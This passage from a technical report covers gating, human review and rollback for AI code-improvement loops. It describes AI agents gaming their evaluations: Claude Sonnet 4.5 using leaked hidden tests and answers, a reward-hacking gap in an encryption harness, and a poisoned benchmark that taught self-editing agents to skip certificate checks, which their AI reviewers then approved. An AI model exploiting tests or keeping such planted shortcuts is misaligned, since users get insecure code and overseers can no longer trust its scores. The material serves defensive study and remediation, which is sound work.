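Most services already have some failures, so the team has to compare the new version with the old one over the same period. If the old version fails on one request in 1,000, the team needs about 23,500 requests on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Repeating the comparison every hour makes a harmless release more likely to cross the limit by chance, so an hourly monitor needs a stricter limit or a sequential test, such as the betting gate described earlier.

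The company may not have enough traffic for these trials. Running three-day trials one after another, it can test only ten changes a month. It could test several changes together, but then it wouldn't know which one caused a failure.

### What a small trial misses

The 30,000-request rule assumes that requests are independent, but failures tend to cluster by customer. Suppose one customer in 200 uses a file format that the new parser can't read. If the canary's 30,000 files come from 50 randomly chosen customers, there is a 78% chance that none of them uses that format. The team should therefore count customers as well as requests.

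Other failures appear only after the trial has ended. A program that never releases some of its memory may run well for a week and then crash. A fault in a month-end report won't show up until the end of the month, and a corrupted record may go unopened until the next tax return.

Some problems appear only at scale. The new parser spreads each file over eight processor cores. When it handles 1% of the files, most cores are free and it is very fast. At 100%, the files compete for the same cores, and the parser may end up slower than the original. Pausing the release at 10% and 50% gives the team a chance to notice the slowdown before it affects everyone.

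### AlphaEvolve's deployments at Google

Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's infrastructure. They report that three of the results went into production or into a chip design, but don't say whether Google deployed the fourth, the attention code.

| Component | Automated score | Checks beyond the score | Human approval | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling rule | Performance in a simulator on past workloads | Recent workloads not used in the search; measurements after release | No approver named | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
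| Tiling rule for a Gemini training kernel | Running time on Google's AI chips | Matrix sizes not used in the search | No approver named | Kernel 23% faster; total training time 1% shorter |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Area and power use | Verification that the circuit still works correctly | Chip designers validated the change | Unnecessary bits removed; included in an upcoming chip |
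| Attention code for a transformer model | Running time | Comparison with the original on random inputs during the search | Experts confirmed the final code for all possible inputs | Core calculation 32% faster; surrounding code 15% faster |

The scheduling rule helps Borg, Google's cluster manager, decide which machine should run a job. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, and that memory is then useless. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine the score

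−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use up both resources at a similar rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.4, because the job would take a fifth of each. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would leave it with 72 gigabytes of memory but only 2 cores. The rule therefore ranks the first machine higher.

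Borg first finds the machines that can run the job, and the rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. Limiting the generated code to ranking protects against mistakes that no test was written to catch.

Novikov and colleagues report that Google deployed the rule across its entire fleet after it beat the existing one on the recent workloads. They don't say whether Google ran a smaller trial first. They chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug a short piece of code.

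Manufactured chips can't be rolled back like software, so the circuit needed especially careful verification. The practical gain was small because the software that turns the design into a physical circuit would have found the same simplification later. That independent result is further evidence that the change is correct.

The attention code probably took the most effort to approve. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code in a format meant for debugging, not for people to edit. Tests on random inputs were enough to guide the search, but only the experts' analysis covered every possible input.

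### How the training kernel closes a loop

Google uses the tiling rule, which divides large matrix multiplications into blocks, to train the Gemini models that write AlphaEvolve's candidates, so an improvement found by one model reduces the cost of training the next.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and say that each pass through the feedback loop takes months. Making a kernel run 1.23 times as fast shortened training by only 1%, so the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the training time. Engineers also save time, because tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of work.

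The rule changes how the chips organise the calculation but not the operation itself, so a bad rule would mainly waste time. However, different block sizes can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and so change the rounding. A short training run with each rule would show whether the rounding differences affect the model.

Novikov and colleagues suggest *distilling* AlphaEvolve's improved performance into the next Gemini models, which means training them to achieve similar results without the search. This more direct link would carry greater risk because errors in accepted programs could then enter the models' training, with the consequences described in the previous section.

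### Encryption code at Google in 2026

In a more recent Google project, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to optimize code that lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*). Within 24 hours on 100 of Google's AI chips, the search cut the time for a central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. It also made two operations in another encryption scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

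The harness for the central operation encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the results and compared them with the correct answers. At first, the tests for one logical operation didn't cover every value in a lookup table with three inputs, and the team had to add the missing values to prevent reward hacking. Three binary inputs have only eight combinations, so testing all of them takes very little compute.

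After the search, a programmer reviews the best program and merges it into the original library. Gorantala and colleagues would like a tool to prove that the old and new programs always give the same result, but they call this an unsolved research problem. One review per search is practical, even if the search has tried thousands of candidates.

AlphaEvolve's largest single gain came from removing a slow conversion between number formats, which cut the running time from about 6.3 to 3.4 milliseconds. This was safe because the numbers at that point always lie between 0 and 255, a range the existing format represents exactly. If someone later changes the code so that larger numbers appear, the results could be wrong without warning. The reviewer should therefore ask for an automatic check of the range, or at least a comment that explains it.

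Gorantala and colleagues also found that speeding up isolated operations didn't make the whole calculation faster. They got better results by changing several operations together and scoring the changes by how long the whole calculation took. Earlier research had similarly found that speeding up a GPU kernel didn't necessarily speed up the model that used it.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta uses a similar system for the models that choose advertisements and other content. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), the system runs continuously in Meta's production infrastructure and writes kernels for hundreds of models. It scores each kernel by dividing the running time of a standard PyTorch version by that of the new kernel, and gives zero to any kernel that crashes or produces wrong answers. In production uses, the new kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions.

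Sometimes there is no other kernel to use in place of an AI-written one. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 kinds of operation to prepare their data. If one of these has no kernel for a new chip, separate servers with ordinary processors have to prepare the data. In one example, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A gate that rejects a correct kernel can therefore delay an entire model.

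KernelEvolve passed all 250 KernelBench problems and all 480 combinations of 160 PyTorch operations and three types of hardware. These results show broad coverage, but other systems have passed KernelBench's checks with kernels that did no real work. Results from complete models are better evidence, although the figures available here come from the company itself. Meta (2026) reports that KernelEvolve let its Andromeda advertising model process over 60% more requests in a given time and raised the training speed of another advertising model on Meta's own chips by more than 25%.

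KernelEvolve is part of a larger agent that also plans and runs experiments on advertising models. Meta (2026) says people oversee that agent at important strategic decisions. That oversight may not include reading each kernel.

### Replacing live code without approval

*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a research system that automatically replaces code while it is in use. The system distributes language-model requests across a group of processors. One part handles the requests and records recent traffic. Another has a language model rewrite the distribution rules and tests each version on the recorded traffic in a simulator. When this second part finds a better version, the live system loads the new code at its next check.

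The release procedure includes neither human approval nor a trial on part of the traffic (a canary). The system is meant to adapt quickly, because rules tuned for steady traffic can do badly during a sudden rush, and a three-day canary would defeat that purpose. In the researchers' tests, the system performed 34% better on average than existing ones, and up to 53% better.

But any error in the simulator can then affect live traffic immediately. Time limits stop candidates that calculate for too long, but they don't catch a plan that the simulator wrongly rates as fast. A company could reduce the risk with a check that takes minutes and needs no reviewer, comparing each new version's real performance with the simulator's prediction and restoring the old rules if the gap is too large.

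### Human approval as a limited resource

Human review still matters because people apply standards that tests leave out. In a 2026 comparison, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Maintainers also reject working code for poor style or design, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many patches were broken. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the comparison measures only their first drafts.

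The number of careful reviews doesn't grow as fast as the amount of code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 merge requests and the activity of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged requests per engineer within a year.

By the end, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many merge requests as in early 2025. Merged requests per engineer, the company's own measure, had reached 2.31 times the earlier level. Factors other than AI tools may explain part of this rise. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that the tools had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. This estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

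The total number of merge requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of merge requests with | Earlier | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of merge requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, since their share nearly tripled while the total more than tripled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved without comment roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the additional code did not receive it.

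The share of merge requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that quality stayed the same. A team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking. These figures also wouldn't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

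The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain from AI tools was small and not statistically significant.

### Review outside one company

Public projects also merge a lot of code without independent review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged requests people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Requests that AI agents made on their own got more attention. Reviewers may trust AI-written code more when a developer submits it under their own name than when an agent submits it.

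Across the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for requests with traces of AI use than for others. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI helped write it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell over time, which suggests that reviewers were reading less closely.

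Studies disagree about whether AI-written code takes longer to review. He and colleagues found that it took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' requests merged faster on average than people's. Its averages come from public projects and may partly reflect easier tasks, whereas He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Merge time is also a poor measure of scrutiny, because a quick approval can mean either a simple change or an inattentive reviewer.

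### Where to spend the reviews

A loop can reduce the number of reviews by submitting only the best program from a whole search, as in the encryption project. It can also attach the information a reviewer needs, such as the tests the program passed, the code it descends from and any assumptions the tests don't cover.

The team then has to decide which changes can be released without human review. He et al. recommend deciding this in advance and keeping track of the code that humans no longer review. A sensible criterion is how much damage a change could do before anyone can reverse it. A change to the colour of a button can go through automated checks and a canary release, while a person should carefully review a change to encryption or stored customer data, even if it is only two lines long.

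Unreviewed changes still need an occasional audit. If a reviewer carefully reads 60 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious fault, the rate of serious faults is probably below 5%, again by the 3/*n* rule. This assumes that the reviewer would recognise every such fault. At 30 minutes per change, the audit takes 30 hours, far less than reviewing thousands of changes, and it can find serious faults in changes that nobody has undone, which the rate of undone changes misses.

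### Decay over many releases

Code can get worse over time even if it passes every review. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. In most runs, the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in a few large functions. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the early versions but didn't stop the decline.

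The benchmark shows a weakness of gates that compare each candidate only with the incumbent. If each release makes a program 2% more complex, no single change looks alarming, but after 35 releases the program is twice as complex. A team can catch this by also comparing the current version with one from several months ago, and by measuring how much work it takes to add a standard feature to each. The agents worked without a reviewer who could ask them to reorganise the code, so the benchmark doesn't show that AI-written software must decay in a company that reviews and reorganises it.

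### Limits on the loop itself

Some companies limit how much a loop may change at a time. Sechdeva, in *Closing the Loop*, describes a system at Salesforce that improves the instructions of an AI generator. The generator writes "skills", which are sets of instructions for AI agents, so the loop changes a scaffold and not product code. Once a week, the system collects reviewers' comments on recent skills and looks for complaints that recur. Several rules restrict what happens next:

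- The loop runs only if reviewers have handled at least 15 merged requests and no earlier proposal from the loop is still open.
- It makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines per cycle.
- Any regression in the tests stops the cycle.
- A successful cycle ends with a draft merge request for a person to review.

In the first six cycles, the loop changed the instructions only twice. When Salesforce changed its formatting conventions, reviewers' complaints increased again, and the loop made five corrections in the seventh cycle. Sechdeva concludes that the system settles when standards are stable and adapts when they change.

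The limit makes each change easy to read, but it doesn't restrict the total. A weekly loop could still change 5,200 lines in a year. A second limit, on the total change since the last full review, would prevent a series of small edits from replacing most of the instructions.

Fewer comments are also ambiguous evidence of success, because reviewers may have less to criticise or may have stopped reading closely, as many did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Sechdeva acknowledges that the method fails when reviewers approve requests without reading them. The occasional careful audit would help here too, because it doesn't depend on how many comments reviewers write.

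Salesforce already merges some low-risk changes without human involvement, after automated tests and an AI review. The company wants to extend this to skills once the AI reviewer is reliable enough. But a similar loop adjusts the reviewer's instructions based on human reactions, so that it stops raising issues people ignore. If people ignore a real problem because they are busy, the reviewer may learn to ignore it too. Testing the reviewer on changes with deliberate faults would show whether this has happened before it is allowed to approve changes to skills on its own.

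OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 concerns a much larger decision, whether to continue a frontier training run. The run would continue only after a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. Unlike a 100-line limit, which controls the size of one change, a safety case has to consider what the whole system could do. People would need time to examine it properly, and the experts who can do so are probably even scarcer than code reviewers.

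## Tracing and removing wrong acceptances

Even a loop with strict limits and careful reviewers will promote some wrong code. People often notice the mistake only after the loop has built many later versions on it.

### How one mistake spreads

In the parser loop, later candidates built on the wrongly accepted parser and had to beat its time, so the gate rejected a correct but slower candidate.

A mistake can also get into the tests. Programmers often write regression tests by running the current program and saving its output as the expected answer. If the team does this with the faulty parser, the new tests will require a postal address to occupy several rows, and a correct parser will fail them. A team that withdraws a program therefore also has to withdraw any tests derived from its output.

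### The odds over a long line of promotions

If each promotion has an independent 2% chance of being wrong and nobody repairs anything, the chance that a line of *n* promotions contains no mistakes is 0.98^*n*. This is about 36% for 50 promotions and under 2% for 200. For a line of 50 to have a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about 0.2%.

The 2% is the share of promotions that are wrong, not the share of bad candidates that pass. In the earlier example, where about 30% of acceptances were wrong, a line of four promotions would have only a 24% chance of containing no wrong ones.

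Later regression tests can stop the decline. Suppose the tests added with each promotion have a 10% chance of exposing any earlier mistake, and the team fully repairs every mistake they expose. The chance that the line has no remaining mistakes after 50 promotions is 82%, and it stays at about that level however long the line gets. But if half of the mistakes are of a kind the tests don't cover, the chance after 50 promotions is only 55%, and it keeps falling as the line gets longer.

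Mistakes that share a cause are concentrated in fewer lines. Suppose one loop in ten has a harness fault that makes 20% of its promotions wrong, and the other nine loops make no mistakes. The average error rate is still 2%, but after 50 promotions 90% of lines are clean and each affected line contains about ten mistakes. One repair to the harness can expose all ten. However, a second search that uses the same harness is a poor backup because it has the same fault.

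### A benchmark that taught insecure code

The main experiment on how such mistakes persist is in Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026). The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a hidden weakness into other programs and into each new version of itself. Roesner and Kohno asked whether a bad benchmark could have a similar effect on coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

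The experiment used five small coding tasks that required fetching data over an encrypted web connection. Such code normally checks the server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. The test servers had certificates that fail this check, so only code that skipped it could pass the tasks. A control benchmark used the same tasks with valid certificates. After several rounds of self-editing, each agent solved ten ordinary tasks that did not require skipping the check, three times each.

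| System | Model | Insecure solutions after the bad benchmark, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) |
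| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |

In all eight control runs, the agents wrote only secure code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine results don't show that the published system is vulnerable. Its original prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool that could carry the fault. Roesner and Kohno changed the prompt to encourage tools that supply reusable code, which they didn't need to do for SICA or Hyperagents. An attacker who controls only the benchmark couldn't make this change.

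Some runs failed even with the altered prompt. In one, gpt-oss-120b wrote a tool that skipped the check by default, but never used the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that were secure by default in the Darwin Gödel Machine but adopted the insecure habit in the other two systems, so the scaffold seems to matter as well as the model. Most of the other security faults that Roesner and Kohno initially tried did not transfer reliably. In a later trial, the agents learned to skip a signature check on web data, and did so in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system.

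These experiments were small, and every benchmark task in them pushed the agent towards the same fault. It isn't known whether a few such tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect. The problem can also arise without an attacker. A company's internal test servers may well use certificates that fail the usual check, and a benchmark built on them would reward the same shortcut.

### Later rounds didn't remove it

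Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue evolving on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks were insecure afterwards:

| System | Clean version of the benchmark | General security benchmark | Benchmark aimed at this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
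| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because code that skips the certificate check still works when the certificate is valid, so the tests never penalised it. The security benchmark included a certificate task, but its wording triggered the insecure habit only about half the time, so the agent had little pressure to change. The benchmark aimed at the fault worked much better, but a team can write one only if it already knows what is wrong. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the instruction behind the fault. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept the old tool alongside a new, secure one.

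The defences Roesner and Kohno tried had mixed results. SICA's three existing model-based reviewers of proposed changes let the insecure instruction through. In one run, the agent pointed out the security problem, but the reviewers' only feedback was to simplify the wording. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer with instructions to veto security problems. In the first round, it approved the change on the grounds that the shortcut applied only to testing, and half of the solutions to the ordinary tasks were insecure. In the second round, it required a secure default, and all the solutions were secure. A veto that ignores benchmark scores might do better, but they did not test one.

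Security-related task names were also an unreliable safeguard. They prevented the signature fault, but a contaminated Hyperagents agent skipped the certificate check even in a task called `secure_fetch`. Roesner and Kohno expect conventional code-scanning tools to catch a fault this obvious, though subtler ones could escape. *EVOMAL (2026)* found similar persistence in another kind of attack, where even after the planted example was gone, agents kept malicious code they had written themselves.

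### A repair in six steps

Roesner and Kohno also found a real harness fault during this work. The containers in which Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved one type of task included the project's version history, which contained the hidden tests and model answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The Hyperagents developers confirmed the leak and the proposed fix. Older models may never have exploited the leak, but a team would have to check the stored transcripts to find out.

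A team that discovers a fault in its own harness can work through these steps:

1. Freeze promotion to every destination, and decide which version will run in the meantime.
2. Fix the harness and give it a new version number.
3. Rescore the stored candidates with the new version.
4. Use the lineage, the record of what each version descends from, to mark everything derived from a wrong acceptance.
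5. Return to the last version that passes the new harness.
6. Restart the search from there.

### A timing fault after 40 promotions

Suppose the parser loop has tried 600 candidates and promoted 40 of them, numbered v1 to v40. These numbers are invented and unrelated to those in the earlier parser example. The harness recorded 120 milliseconds for v40, but an engineer notices that it takes 330 milliseconds in production on the same files. The harness's figure is too low because its clock stops when the main program finishes, even if helper processes are still working.

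The team stops the loop and puts the original parser, which is slow but correct, back into production. It then repairs the clock, calls the new harness version 1.1, and tests it with a parser built to add a 500-millisecond delay in a helper process. Version 1.1 records the delay, which version 1.0 misses. Rescoring all 600 candidates at two minutes each takes 20 hours.

| Version | Time with harness 1.0 | Time with harness 1.1 |
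|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 ms | 800 ms |
| v17 | 310 ms | 310 ms |
| v18 | 240 ms | 390 ms |
| v25 | 180 ms | 350 ms |
| v40 | 120 ms | 330 ms |

Version v18 was the first to use a helper process, and it was actually slower than v17. All 22 later promotions descend from v18, so the team marks all 23 versions and returns to v17. Together, those 23 promotions had made the parser 20 milliseconds slower.

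Rescoring can also recover useful candidates that the gate rejected, if the loop has kept them. The gate rejected 338 candidates after v18. One of them had removed the helper process from v25, and was rejected because this raised the recorded time from 180 to 260 milliseconds. It is correct and 50 milliseconds faster than v17. Since it descends from v18 and is the best of hundreds of rescored candidates, the team should review it and time it on new files before promoting it.

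Some of the changes in the marked versions must have helped, because the true time fell from 390 to 330 milliseconds between v18 and v40. The agent can try these changes again on the restored version.

Rescoring every candidate can take too much compute. If each evaluation takes 100 compute-hours, 600 candidates would take 60,000. A binary search over 40 promotions finds the first bad one in at most six tests. The team tests v20, then v10 if v20 is bad or v30 if it is good, and continues halving the range. This works only if every later version inherits the fault, and it doesn't examine the rejected candidates.

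### If the old scores stay in the archive

A repaired harness will score new candidates correctly, but old scores can still misdirect the loop if the team skips the rescoring. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested what happens without rescoring. Their loops optimised programs that check a user's permission before acting. One shortcut, storing and reusing the result of the check, saved time and passed every test. After eight rounds, the researchers added a rule that allowed permission to be withdrawn elsewhere without the program detecting it. The shortcut then led to unauthorised actions. The old scores had been right when the loop recorded them, but they now misdirected it just as faulty scores would.

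The researchers ran 48 searches, using selection functions from the Darwin Gödel Machine. With the old scores, 22 searches continued to select an unsafe program, although each of their archives contained a correct one. With updated scores, all 48 selected a correct program. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 3 of the 48 programs selected with the updated scores were unsafe, compared with 25 of those selected with the old scores. Rescoring couldn't reveal faults that the tests used for rescoring also missed.

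If there isn't time to rescore everything, the version in use should come first. In another 72 searches, applying the new tests only to the parents of new candidates left 22 unsafe programs in use, while applying them only to the version in use left none that those tests could detect.

Freezing promotion can also keep a bad program in use. Many loops keep the current program until a better one passes, even if the current one now fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had two models each attempt to repair 42 failed programs. In 14 of these 84 cases, both proposed repairs also failed, so this rule left the unsafe program running. Restoring the original program made all 14 safe. The original was always correct in these experiments, but a real team has to test its fallback under the current rules. If no version passes, the program should stop until one does.

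The success of a repair also depends on which version of the code the agent edits. In a comparison that began with 42 failed programs, editing the failed code left 14 unsafe programs after six rounds, while editing the original code left one. The gap was largest for Qwen3 Coder, and stronger models repaired far more of the failed programs. This supports restarting from a clean ancestor rather than patching the latest version, at least with weaker models. The tasks were small and the tests reliable, so a large codebase could be harder to repair.

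### How reliable a rescore is

A rescore can differ from the original result even if nobody has changed the tests. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, six times each. In 23 cases (1.2%), the new verdict differed from the recorded one every time:

- Seven differences came from a revised list of required tests.
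- Nine came from tests that needed the internet, which the rerun did not provide.
- Seven had no known cause, and they disappeared on a second computer.

The best agent and the ranking of the three system versions stayed the same. But the best agent had led by 13 tasks out of 200, so this is weak evidence about close decisions. The researchers also did not retest the loop's intermediate choices, and a different early choice could have led to different agents.

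A team should rerun both the old and new harnesses on the same computers and stored candidates, because about 1% of verdicts can change on their own. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models (2026)* recommends this comparison for any change to an evaluator, along with a protected reference that shows whether the new decisions are better. For the parser, the reference could be an outside clock.

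The repair may also reject correct code. Ding and colleagues tried an offline harness that stored only the software packages needed by the reference solution. The reference passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they needed different packages. All six passed once those packages were available. The selected tasks were likely to have this problem, so the failure rate isn't typical, but a team should rerun its known-good programs after every repair.

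### Undoing a promotion at each destination

In an archive, the team can bar a program and its descendants from serving as parents. Keeping the files is better than deleting them, because the team may have to rescore them again after a later repair. In production, rolling back the parser doesn't fix the damaged tables, so the team has to reprocess every customer file from that period.

A scaffold is harder to restore if the agent has changed settings or files while running. If an edit raised a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, nobody can undo it without knowing the old value. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed changes to a simulated scaffold in 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing each one. In 197 cases, the change improved the agent but failed a check that it could be undone. The undo instructions could handle settings, prompts and tools, but not, for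 example, files or network connections. With additional commands for these, an automatic procedure could undo 191 of the 197 changes. The procedure used information recorded before each change, so a team has to save the old state in advance.

A trained model takes the most work to repair. According to *Agentic Visual Generation (2026)*, a team may have to return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or start a new training run. Suppose a wrong program entered the training data at step 6,000 of 10,000, and the team saved a checkpoint every 2,500 steps. The team can return to step 5,000 and repeat the second half of the training without that program. If nobody recorded when the program entered, the team has to repeat the whole run.

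All the code that the model wrote after training on the wrong program also counts as descended from it. Further training against the fault would take fewer resources than going back to the model as it was before it learned from the program. But Roesner and Kohno found that faults persisted in scaffolds, which is a reason to doubt that ordinary good examples would be enough. Their experiments didn't change any model's weights, so the comparison is only suggestive.

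### What to record

These repairs depend on records that the loop has to make at the time of each promotion. For v18, a record might look like this:

```
version:      parser v18
code:         complete source, with its hash
sources:      v17 (parent); v9 and v15 (also in the prompt)
generator:    model version, scaffold version, full prompt
harness:      1.0, with hashes of the tests and system image
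seeds:        4417 (generator), 92 (sample files)
scores:       40 of 40 tests; 240, 238 and 243 ms
approved by:  gate rule 3; engineer who merged it
promoted to:  archive, production
```

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The system image is a copy of the operating system and packages used in the test. The record must include the complete source code because a seed alone may not reproduce the program, especially if the model runs on another company's servers and changes without notice. Ding and colleagues ran into a related problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which removes any changes to test files before it scores a patch. Rerunning the patch as the agent wrote it would not have repeated the original evaluation.

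The list of sources has to include every program shown in the prompt. Many loops show the model several earlier programs, and it can copy a fault from any of them. If a tenth of the archive is faulty and each prompt contains five randomly chosen programs, 41% of prompts include at least one faulty program. Tracing only the official parents would miss many of a faulty program's descendants. Tracing all sources will eventually mark most of the archive, so marked programs should be rescored, then kept or removed based on their new scores.

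*Agentic Artifact Creation (2026)* recommends treating every lasting change to an agent as a separate patch with a record of its origin, its scope and how to undo it. *The Log is the Agent (2026)* describes a system that logs each self-modification as an event. A team could replay a run up to just before a change, then compare how it continues with and without the change. This comparison would help the team judge a suspect promotion, but it has only been proposed, not tested.

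### Signed build provenance

Ordinary software development already has a way to protect some of these records. *Build provenance* is a statement of which source code and build process produced a file, and the build service signs it so that others can detect changes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for this and related practices. Its latest version also covers how organisations protect source code.

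A promotion loop could sign its records in the same way. A signed record for v18 would show that this exact code came from this run and that harness 1.0 timed it at 240 milliseconds. The signing key has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that can delete log markers could use the key to forge a good record.

The signature wouldn't show that 240 milliseconds was the true time. SLSA lists code quality as outside its scope, and it doesn't identify organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, every record could have been genuine and correctly signed, because the agents did pass the benchmark.

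Attackers have published malicious software with valid provenance. The Hacker News' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm Packages Deliver Multi-Stage Botnet Malware* (2026) describes a July 2026 case on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attackers gained permission to change a project's source code, and the project's own release process then built and signed their version.

The same thing happened to another npm package that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The malicious version was the latest release for about 36 minutes. Users got no warning from its provenance, but the public log recorded the exact source code change behind the release, so investigators knew where to start.
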